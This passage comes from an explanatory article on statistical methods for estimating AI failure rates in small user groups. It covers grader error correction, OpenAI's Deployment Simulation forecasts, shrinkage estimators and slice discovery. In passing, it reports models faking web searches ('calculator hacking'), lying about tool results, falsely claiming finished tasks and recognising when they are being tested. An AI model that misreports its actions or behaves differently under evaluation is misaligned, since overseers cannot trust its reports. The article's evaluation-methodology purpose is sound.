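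The developer doesn't need this correction to claim that every group's failure rate is below 1%, provided it decides in advance to make the claim only if none of the 50 samples contains a failure. The developer would make this claim falsely only if the worst group had a failure rate of at least 1% but no failures in its 300 sampled conversations, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. But a single failure in any sample would prevent the developer from making the claim.

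### When the grader makes mistakes

The bounds above also assume that the grader is always right. Large samples usually require an AI grader, which will miss some failures and wrongly flag some good responses. If it makes these mistakes at constant rates, the measured failure rate is

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

The detection rate is the fraction of failures that the grader flags, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of good responses that it flags. If a grader catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of good responses, Group A's true failure rate of 0.05% would appear as about 0.15%, and two-thirds of the flagged conversations would contain no failure. When failures are rare, a small false alarm rate therefore matters more than a moderate number of misses.

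The same grader would raise C's measured rate only from 10% to 10.09%. But it would raise the measured overall rate from 0.114% to 0.214% and lower C's apparent share of all failures from 44% to 24%. Nearly half of all flagged conversations would be false alarms, almost all of them from A.

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula removes the bias:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

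This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978. Pinterest applies it when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Estimating the false alarm rate takes human labels, and the rule of three applies to those too. To show that a grader flags fewer than 0.1% of C's good responses, people would have to confirm that about 3,000 of C's responses are good, and the grader must have flagged none of them.

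Error rates measured on all traffic may not apply to a particular group. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested an AI judge that checked whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalog. The judge was wrong 2.3% of the time for MovieLens, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. Correcting for the judge's errors separately in each catalog didn't always work. Only three of the labeled MovieLens recommendations were missing from the catalog, which left so little data on the judge's errors that three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

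A group can therefore appear to have a high failure rate only because the grader makes more mistakes on its responses. Suppose B had the same true failure rate as A, 0.05%, but the grader wrongly flagged 2% of B's good responses because they were in a language it graded less accurately. B's measured rate would be 2.05%, about 14 times A's measured rate.

If the grader's error rates are the same for every group, they shrink the measured differences between groups. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a model were right 95% of the time for one group and 55% for another, the rates measured with this judge would be 87% and 63%, a gap of 24 points instead of 40.

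Missed failures matter most when the grader flags none in a sample. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge of agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a grader caught a fifth of individual failures in C, 50 conversations without a flag would put the upper bound on C's failure rate at about 30% instead of 6%. If the grader's detection rate is unknown, a measured failure rate of 0% sets no upper bound, and only independent human grading can provide one.

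### Testing a new model on old conversations

Random samples of a model's traffic normally become available only after its release. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses conversations with an older model to forecast how often a new one will fail. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

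The method starts with a random user message from recent traffic. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to that point, discards the rest and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the reply for 20 categories of failure, such as help with self-harm, invented facts and lies about what a tool returned. A separate automated audit looks for types of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. After the release, OpenAI grades the new model's real replies in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

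The conversations come from real users, so they contain few signs that the model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each set of conventional tests as tests.

OpenAI finalized the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before the researchers had looked at the real failure rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The researchers also compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which come from conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the challenging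 prompts predicted seven. Across all categories, Deployment Simulation's accuracy was 84%.

The method helped less when little had changed from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's failure rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all categories was no better. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast for all the models was off by a factor of 1.5.

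OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches mentioned earlier. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. When Williams and colleagues re-ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, they found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

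This error also carries over to estimates for small groups. Dividing the predicted rate by a share of 0.5% would suggest that a group of C's size could encounter calculator hacking in at most 0.34% of replies, when the real rate allows up to 7%.

Changes in the mix of conversations caused less error, but they could matter more after the launch of a major product or feature. A single model's failure rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing system prompts then. The researchers suggest sampling the most recent conversations available.

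### A 30% failure rate below the detection threshold

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misalignment in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. To test this, they audited about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that the audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times. They divided the 5% risk of error among the ten types, as they had with the 50 groups, which left 0.5% for each. A type expected to appear 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the limit is 20 in 700,000, or 0.00286%.

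The audit found no new type of problem. The only evidence that it can detect one is that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where the behavior was fairly common. It might have missed a rarer or subtler problem, even one that appeared more than ten times.

Even a perfect audit would allow a high failure rate in a small group. For a group with 0.01% of the units, the limit is

0.003% / 0.01% = 30%.

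Such a group would supply about 70 of the 700,000 conversations. A new type of failure could occur in 20 of them, or about 29%, without exceeding the threshold. If OpenAI could identify and grade those 70 conversations and found no failures, the upper bound on the group's failure rate would be about 4%. Most of the difference between 29% and 4% arises because a new type of failure must appear ten times before the audit can be expected to notice it.

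The sample can't put an upper limit on the failure rate for groups that OpenAI left out of it, such as users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. Williams and colleagues tested coding agents separately, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, with another AI model imitating the results of tool calls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes forecasts from internal Codex traffic. Employees may use Codex differently from customers, so these tests don't replace a sample of customers' sessions.

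Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. They suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the uneven sampling, much as Pinterest does. But they don't discuss failures that are common in a small group in their limitations section, and they publish no failure rates by language, age or other user characteristics.

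Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations. They note that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size, which follows from the rule of three.

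The forecasts were usually of the right order of magnitude, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat has few conversations of that kind, and about two-thirds of those in the sample had only one or two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll don't report results by user group or language either. But since the conversations are public, other researchers could sort them by language and grade each group separately. A language with 0.5% of the sample would supply about 500 conversations. If none of them failed, the upper bound on that language's failure rate would be 0.6%.

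## Estimating failure rates for many small groups at once

Grading each group separately works for a language with 500 sampled conversations, but groups shrink quickly when developers combine features such as language, age and subject. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by gender, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often leave out such groups or merge them into "other", which hides problems specific to one group.

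With so few graded cases in each group, some estimates will also be unusually high or low by luck. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each noisy estimate toward the value predicted from the other groups. Statistical agencies have long used it to estimate figures such as average income for small places. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to medical prediction models, and Herlihy and colleagues later got more accurate estimates by modeling the error rates directly. In tests of language models, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) reduced the mean squared error by about 30% on average compared with estimating each group separately. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also used results from other customers testing the same model.

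A more recent method combines shrinkage with an automated grader. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) builds it in steps, starting from each group's own data.

### Adding an AI grader to a small human sample

A group's direct estimate is the failure rate among its own graded conversations, weighted if some conversations were more likely to be selected than others. Suppose people grade 100 of group C's 5,000 weekly conversations in the invented service and find 10 failures. The direct estimate is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points.

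An AI grader can cheaply score all 5,000 conversations. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses those scores to correct for an unlucky sample:

corrected rate = human failure rate in sample + (AI flag rate in whole group − AI flag rate in sample).

Suppose the AI grader flags 14% of all of C's conversations but 16% of those in the sample. The sample probably has a higher failure rate than C's conversations overall, so the corrected rate is 10% + (14% − 16%) = 8%. A grader that flags too many conversations doesn't bias the result, because the excess appears in both flag rates and cancels out.

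The grader's mistakes add noise. Suppose that for every 100 conversations in C, it catches eight of the ten failures and wrongly flags six of the 90 good responses. The standard error then falls only from 3 points to 2.8, and a worse grader could push it above 3. Multiplying the term in brackets by a slope, λ, addresses this problem. With these error rates, the best λ is about 0.55, which gives a corrected rate of 8.9% and a standard error of 2.3 points. If the AI grader is useless, λ should be close to zero, which leaves the direct estimate almost unchanged. Kawano and colleagues estimate one λ from all the groups together.

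Evaluators can also pool data across groups to learn how the AI grader's scores relate to human ones, then correct each group's estimate with its own labels. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, measured how much three language models changed their answers to election questions when users stated their race or party. They made 72 comparisons, with human labels for only 40 pairs of answers in each. For each comparison, they learned this relationship from the other 71, then corrected the remaining error with the comparison's own labels. This narrowed the confidence intervals without assuming that the comparisons were alike. But in tests with simulated human labels, choosing λ from so few labels made the intervals too narrow, so they fixed λ at 1 for the human data.

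### The Fay–Herriot model

The corrected rate for C still depends on people grading enough of C's conversations. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a way to borrow from other groups in 1979. Their model first predicts each group's rate from a regression across all groups, using features such as the AI grader's flag rate in each group. It then takes a weighted average:

shrunk rate = γ × group's own estimate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate

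γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

Here d is the variance of the group's own estimate (its standard error squared), and σ² is the variance of the groups' true rates around the predictions. If C's standard error is 3 points and groups' true rates typically differ from their predictions by 3 points, then γ is 0.5, and C's own estimate and its prediction count equally. As people grade more conversations, d shrinks and γ approaches 1, so the combined estimate for a large group depends mostly on the group's own estimate.

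Kawano and colleagues apply this formula to the corrected rates instead of the direct ones, which they call prediction-powered smoothing. They also extend it to groups arranged in a hierarchy, such as dialects within languages within regions:

true rate = predicted rate + region effect + language effect + dialect effect.

If the AI fails more often than predicted in most dialects of a language, the language effect raises the estimated failure rate for a dialect of that language with few graded conversations. The method estimates from the data how much the effects at each level vary, so a level that makes no difference gets effects close to zero.

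### Results on a benchmark and on chat ratings

Kawano and colleagues tested these methods on two datasets in which every unit already had a grade. They drew a random 10% of the units 100 times and compared the estimates with the true group averages.

The first dataset has 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, answered by Microsoft's phi-4 model and divided into 34 task types. A 10% sample gives about 27 questions per type. The predictors were earlier models' results on the same questions, rather than an AI grader's scores. They included whether a small general-purpose model answered the question correctly and what share of about 2,200 earlier models did.

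| Method | Typical error, one small model's answers | Typical error, share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Corrected, λ fixed at 1 | 10.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Corrected, λ estimated | 8.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Direct estimate, shrunk | 7.2 points | 6.7 points |
| Corrected estimate, shrunk | 7.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Corrected estimate, shrunk along hierarchy | 7.0 points | 5.9 points |

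The best result was nearly as accurate as direct estimates from twice as many questions, which had a typical error of 5.6 points. Most of the gain came from the predictors, since shrinking the direct estimates toward a common average without any predictors reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 93% to 95% of the time.

The second dataset, PRISM, has 68,371 chatbot responses that users rated from 1 to 100 for satisfaction. Combining 21 language models with three types of conversation gives 63 groups, with about 108 ratings each in a 10% sample. GPT-5-nano predicted every rating for about six dollars in total. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with users' ratings of single responses, but 0.93 with group averages. Shrinkage reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5 when the predictors also included details of the conversation.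 One of these details was whether the user had chosen the response over others, a strong clue to satisfaction that most services wouldn't have.

Neither dataset tests the methods on rare failures. If a group's sample contains no failures, its estimated variance is zero, so γ is 1 and the formula treats a 0% failure rate as certain. Kawano and colleagues left such groups out of the accuracy figures, on average fewer than one of the 34 task types. At group A's failure rate of 0.05%, a sample of 100 conversations would contain no failures 95% of the time. A developer monitoring rare failures would therefore face this problem in most groups.

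### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

The hierarchy improved the estimates on the benchmark but worsened the best estimates on PRISM, so a developer has to choose a method for each dataset. Kawano and colleagues choose by cross-validation. They split each group's sample into five parts, apply each method to four of them, and compare the resulting estimate with the direct estimate from the fifth.

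The fifth part is itself small and noisy, so a simple comparison exaggerates the error. On PRISM, the resulting estimate was four times the true error of the chosen method. Kawano and colleagues subtract this noise. They also correct for chance errors that all five parts share, because otherwise a method that fits the sample's random quirks would look better than it is. Their corrected score was off by 7% on average. Using it to choose a method worked about as well as fitting the methods on half of the sample and testing them on the other half, which gave an estimate 2.6 times the true error.

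### How shrinkage turns 10% into 1.9%

An accurate score can still favor a method that fails for one group. Suppose C's direct estimate is 10% with a standard error of 3 points, the regression predicts 1%, and groups typically differ from their predictions by 1 point. Then

γ = 1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1

shrunk rate = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

C's true failure rate is 10%, which matches the direct estimate but falls outside the 95% interval around the shrunk rate (about 0% to 3.8%). If people graded 900 conversations and 10% failed, the standard error would fall to 1 point, but the shrunk rate would still be only 5.5%.

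The formula follows correctly from its assumptions. If true rates varied around the predictions in a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 1 point, a true rate of 10% would be nine standard deviations away, and bad luck in the sample would be a better explanation. But that assumption is wrong for C, and the developer is measuring small groups in order to find ones like it.

A validation score that averages accuracy over groups won't reveal the problem. Suppose there are 50 groups, all with standard errors of 3 points, and only C departs from the assumptions. Shrinkage halves the typical error across the groups, from 3 points to 1.5, but understates C's rate by about 8 points, so it would still get the better score. For PRISM, Kawano and colleagues also weight each group by its share of traffic, which would make an error in a group as small as C count even less.

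Fogliato and colleagues warn that their intervals have the stated coverage only on average across all groups. With 50 groups, the intervals could miss the true rates of the same two groups every time and still have 96% coverage if they always contained the other 48. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases estimates toward "less disparity", which can make a model look fairer than it is.

### Can shrinkage leave C visible?

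The developer can change the prediction, the assumptions or what the report publishes. The first two approaches would have these effects on C's reported rate:

| Change to the method | C's reported rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| Estimate the variation from all 50 groups, including C | 3.0% |
| Model the counts of failures directly | 5.5% |
| Use a prior that tolerates outliers | 6.3% |
| Use a predictor that gives 8% for C | 8.2% |

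In practice, developers have to estimate how much failure rates vary between groups, and C's own high rate raises that estimate. With 50 groups, this helps C only slightly. But *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation* (2021) explains that a single extreme outlier can raise the estimated variation so much that every group reverts to its direct estimate, and the benefit of sharing data is lost.

Modeling the counts directly helps because the normal approximation in the Fay–Herriot model fits rare failures badly. The standard error of 3 points comes from the observed rate of 10%. If the true rate were 1.9%, only about one in 45,000 samples of 100 would contain ten or more failures. Modeling the counts with the same prediction and the same variation between groups takes this into account and gives an estimate of 5.5%.

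Better predictors help most, provided they work for C. An AI grader that recognizes C's failures would flag many of C's conversations and raise the predicted failure rate. But if the grader misses most failures in C's language, the predicted rate might be only 2%, and the shrunk rate would be 2.8%. On the benchmark, Kawano and colleagues found that two predictors could be equally accurate on single questions but differ greatly in how well they predicted group averages, so a predictor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it would improve the estimate for C.

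A prior is the assumption about how the groups' true rates vary. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, recommend one that expects most groups to lie close to their predictions but allows a few to lie very far away. For a group far from its prediction, they show that

shrunk rate ≈ direct estimate − 2d / (direct estimate − predicted rate).

In percentage points, this gives 10 − 18/9 = 8 for C. But the approximation requires a gap much larger than the standard error, and C's gap is only three standard errors. The full calculation, with the prior's scale set to 1 point, gives about 6.3%. If people had graded only 20 conversations and found two failures, the direct estimate would still be 10%, but this prior would give about 2%.

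In Bhadra and Polson's analysis of lip cancer in Scotland, the prior identified districts with exceptionally high or low rates that smoothing between neighbors had suppressed, although smoothing predicted held-out districts better overall. The prior also can't be used to distinguish a group that is truly different from one with an unlucky sample. *Benchmarking Priors* (2026) notes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice and assumes that outliers reflect real differences between groups.

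Publishing both estimates avoids having to settle this in advance. The report would give C's direct estimate as 10% (95% interval 4% to 16%) and its shrunk estimate as 1.9% (0% to 3.8%), and readers could see that they conflict. Some conflicts will be false alarms, because even if all 50 groups fit the assumptions, about one would by chance have a direct estimate more than 6 points above its prediction.

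The developer can check C by grading another 100 random conversations from it. The new sample has a 98% chance of containing at least five failures if C's true failure rate is 10%, but only a 4% chance if the true rate is 1.9%. The first sample shouldn't count, because the developer chose to check C because of that sample's high failure rate.

Miller and colleagues make a related recommendation, which is to compare how well the shared model and a simple model of each group fit data not used for fitting, and to go back to direct estimates if the shared model does worse. But this comparison could also miss C if the shared model fits the other 49 groups well.

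### Grading mostly bad responses

All these methods rely on a probability sample, whereas the conversations that reach human graders often come from complaints or automatic flags. Kawano and colleagues used PRISM to show what happens if a developer treats such conversations as a random sample. Users rated the responses they had chosen 81.7 on average and the ones they rejected 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which a rejected response was about twice as likely to appear as a chosen one.

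The satisfaction estimates were too low, and larger samples did not reduce the bias. The 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong values, so they contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time.

The same would happen with failure rates. Suppose a failed conversation in C is twice as likely to reach a human grader as a good one. The measured failure rate would be about 18% instead of 10%, no matter how many conversations people graded. With 25 graded conversations, the interval would typically run from 3% to 33%, wide enough to include the true rate. With 2,500, it would narrow to about 17% to 20% and exclude the true rate.

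Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this problem, because it estimates the AI grader's errors from the same biased sample. In PRISM, users' ratings of chosen and rejected responses differed by about 28 points, but the AI grader's scores differed by only about 5. The grader's scores were therefore little help in detecting that the sample contained too many rejected responses. Shrinkage doesn't help either if every group's sample is biased in the same direction.

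The developer can't remove the bias by weighting, because that requires knowing each conversation's chance of selection, and nobody knows the chance that a user will complain. The developer can't estimate that chance from the graded conversations, because they contain no information about failures that nobody reported. The bias may also differ between groups. If the complaint form is only in English, few failures in C's language may reach a grader, and C could look safer than groups where the model fails less often. Complaints are still useful for finding out how the model fails, but 100 random conversations would be better than 2,500 from complaints for estimating how often it fails in C.

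## Finding failing groups that nobody has named

Developers can calculate failure rates only for groups that their data identifies. If nobody has recorded which users of the invented service speak a certain dialect, breaking down results by country, age or subject may not show that the model fails them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* likewise notes that testing a model on a subset of medical images requires metadata that identifies the subset. Researchers have therefore developed methods, known as slice discovery, that search graded cases for unlabeled groups with unusually many failures. These methods can find groups that nobody thought to check, but they also produce many false leads.

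### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named the problem "hidden stratification". A diagnosis such as lung cancer covers several kinds of tumor that look different, and a high overall score can hide poor results on one of them. The researchers looked for such cases in three ways.

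One way to find failing groups that nobody has named is to have a radiologist label subtypes in the test images. A model that detects hip fractures caught 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of all the fractures but about a third of those the model missed.

A radiologist also looked through another model's mistakes on chest X-rays and noticed that it often missed collapsed lungs when the image showed no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one, so the model had probably learned to look for the drain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain are the ones who still need treatment, and their lives may be in danger.

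Finally, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an algorithm to cluster the images of collapsed lungs by the model's internal representation of each image, without any information about drains. Only 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The clusters roughly matched the groups that the radiologist had noticed. The algorithm was less successful with X-rays of bones and joints, where its two clusters contained nearly equal proportions of the known subtypes.

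### How an automated search works

Suppose the developer of the invented service has graded a large sample of conversations but doesn't know that group C exists. Most search methods first use another AI model to turn each conversation into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Similar conversations get similar vectors, so conversations in C's dialect should lie close together even though nobody has labeled them.

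The next step is to look for regions with too many failures. Domino, a method introduced by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, sorts cases into clusters by their content and by how the model handled them. In simplified form, the strength of a case's membership in a cluster is proportional to

cluster size × fit of the vector × (fit of the outcome)^γ.

The outcome consists of the model's answer and the correct answer. If γ is zero, the clusters depend only on content and may mix failures with successes. If γ is very high, a cluster may consist of failures that have little else in common.

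Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for the group directly. They link each case to its nearest neighbors, then choose a set of limited size that maximizes

total loss of the chosen cases + λ × number of links between them.

With λ at zero, this would pick out the worst cases, which form the worst possible group from the first section. A higher λ favors cases that resemble each other, so that someone might be able to describe them.

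The developer then needs a description in words, such as "questions in this dialect about rent". Domino produces one automatically, because it uses vectors from a model that places images and text in the same space. With other methods, people usually look through the cases and write the description themselves. Finally, the developer measures the failure rate on new cases that fit the description.

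### Do these methods find the right groups?

Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 tests using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each test, a model did badly on a group the researchers already knew about. They had made the group rare in the training data, for example, or given many of its members wrong labels. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name of the group in 35% of the tests.

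Yu and colleagues' method did better than Domino on a benchmark from the same work. On average, 47% to 61% of the ten cases it ranked highest belonged to the known failing group, depending on why the model failed on that group, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. But as Yu and colleagues point out, such benchmarks can only contain groups that somebody has already labeled, so they may overlook other patterns of failure.

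A description can also sound convincing and be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed sets of 20 photos to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detection model failed. They then collected photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy on that object.

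| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another search method | 49% |
| Random mistakes by the model | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. Three students described each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets that the search methods produced. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those sets. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out a group's failures even when the model does well on the rest of the group. For example, 20 photos of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong don't show how often it fails on such photos in general.

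Descriptions by a separate AI model may also miss the real reason for the failures, according to Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) in *CB-SLICE*. Their method works on models that first identify concepts such as "dark skin" and then base the diagnosis on them, so researchers can change one concept at a time and see how the result changes. Chatbots generally aren't built this way. The method also clusters only failures, so it can show what a group of failures has in common but not how often the model fails on cases with those features.

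### Low accuracy in groups with no label

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that a search can reveal more than recorded traits do, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They used a simplified version of Domino to divide medical images into 15 groups. They fitted the groups on one part of the data and measured the models' accuracy on another, so luck in the search can't explain the low scores.

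On chest X-rays, the search consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while accuracy for most groups was around 90%. Splitting the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no group with accuracy that low. The groups found by the search also did not match any of these attributes well, so a hospital would know that the model had a weakness but not which patients to warn.

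The model was only 5% accurate on one group of 738 skin lesion images. Of these, 721 showed benign lesions, so nearly all of the roughly 700 mistakes must have been benign lesions that the model called malignant. The method also uses the model's predictions to form the groups. Since few lesions in the data were malignant, almost any group of "malignant" predictions would have low accuracy. The 5% figure may therefore reflect the model's overall tendency to raise false alarms more than a problem with a particular kind of lesion.

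### Three or four false alarms in 1,000 groups

A search across many groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose every conversation in group B of the invented service has the same 1% chance of failure, so there is no failing subgroup to find. The developer grades 100,000 of B's conversations and clusters them by content into 1,000 groups of 100. The average group has one failure, but each group has a 0.34% chance of five or more, so about three or four of the 1,000 groups will appear to have a failure rate of at least 5%.

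The developer can screen out false alarms with a held-out check, which uses conversations that played no part in the search. The developer grades 100 new conversations from each suspicious group and again requires at least five failures. The chance that any of the false alarms passes is about 1%. A real subgroup with a 10% failure rate would have a 98% chance of passing each round and a 95% chance of passing both. The check adds 300 or 400 conversations to the 100,000 already graded.

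The developer must assign the new conversations to groups without looking at whether they failed. If failure helps determine which group a conversation belongs to, the group will have a high failure rate in any sample.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) found such false leads in real results. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents, and compared its error rates on questions with and without each of 34 properties. In the part of the data used for the search, the error rates differed by at least ten percentage points for 20 of the properties. They then shuffled the properties' yes-or-no labels among the questions, which made the labels meaningless, to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

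Only one property, a high density of entity phrases such as names, exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest. On held-out questions the difference was only 5 points, below the 10 the researchers required. They note that the difference could still be real, although the search probably exaggerated it.

A strict check can also miss real groups. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. They confirmed the difference in about 80% of simulations only when it was 36 to 47 points. The simulated group made up half of the questions, and a rare group would usually be harder to confirm. A developer who runs a small search and confirms nothing therefore has little evidence that the model's failure rate is similar across groups.

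### What "6% to 75%" refers to

The groups are much larger in the MIT work on chest X-rays mentioned in the first section. Jarvis quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the model that performs best on average could be the worst model for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. This range is the share of the data affected, not the model's failure rate.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each type of data in one setting, such as a few hospitals, and tested them in another. Overall, models that did better in the original setting also did better in the new one. The study then searched for the largest set of new cases on which this relationship was reversed, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between the models' accuracy in the original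 setting and on those cases.

For chest X-rays, the set contained 55,000 of 71,433 images, which the study gives as 75%. For pictures of objects in different artistic styles, it contained 250 of 3,929, or 6%. The other datasets fell in between, including one of online comments at 50%. These percentages are the share of cases on which models that looked better tended to do worse than other models. The better-looking models could still get most of these cases right. For example, a model with 95% accuracy in the original setting might get 80% of them right, while a model with 90% accuracy might get 82% right. A correlation of −0.3 also allows many exceptions, so it doesn't show that the best model becomes the worst.

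The researchers chose cases that would produce this reversal, but selection alone doesn't explain it. Random sets of cases showed the usual positive relationship, and the reversal also appeared in models that weren't used in the search. It did not appear in general models that handle both images and text, which had not been trained on the original setting. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean those models are robust, because both settings may have been new to them, or their training may have included the test data. Still, the 6% to 75% range shouldn't be applied to chatbots.

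These sets are also hard to act on. The search chooses images one by one, so it gives no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs. Certain attributes were only modestly more common in the chest X-ray set than in the full data. When the researchers had AI models describe the sets of everyday photos, the descriptions were unreliable, and one suggestion was "x-ray or radiographic". Some features that models rely on may have no description. Salaudeen and colleagues cite research in which AI could predict patients' race from chest X-rays using features that people have not been able to identify.

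### Searching through text

An image classifier's answer is usually right or wrong, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this work. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, possibly because it associates cold places with the north. A search program could then propose a question about Ulaanbaatar and Paris, and a person would confirm that the model makes the same kind of mistake. Each answer from the person helps the program choose which case to ask about next.

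They tested this idea on online comments that people had labeled for toxicity and for other features, such as the identity group mentioned or readers' reactions. A classifier learned to recognize one group at a time from Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations. The most effective strategy was to ask people to label the comments the classifier was least certain about. This came close to the accuracy of training on all the labels while using only 2% to 10% of them. In the best case, the classifier used 250 of 12,504 labels and was 85.8% accurate at recognizing comments that readers disagreed with.

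The saving is useful, but the experiment tested whether the program could learn to recognize groups that people had already defined, not whether it could find new ones. Comments that mentioned women or Christians were easier to recognize than comments that made readers sad, probably because they share more words. Accuracy can also be misleading for rare groups. Group C has 0.5% of the traffic, so a classifier that never assigned any conversation to it would be 99.5% accurate.

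*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict existing text, so no answers need to be graded. It represents each word by 768 numbers that capture its meaning in context, plus the probability each model gave that word. A program then breaks these numbers down into 3,000 features, each active for a particular kind of word in a particular context. The researchers keep the features on which one model clearly predicts better than the other, and a language model describes them in words. The researchers then correct or remove bad descriptions by hand.

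They applied the method to about 80 million words, using Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models. They found the most differences between Llama and OLMo models of the same size, although the average scores of those models were almost identical. For example, OLMo was better at predicting certain semicolons and commas, and Llama was better at predicting quotation marks. The researchers chose eight differences to test in text that the two larger models wrote freely, and six appeared as expected.

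The method can therefore find differences that an average hides, but a developer would still have to grade replies to find out whether a difference matters to anyone. A difference in predicting commas, for example, is not a failure for any user. The comparison also won't reveal a problem with a dialect if both models handle it equally badly.

### Groups that a search can't see

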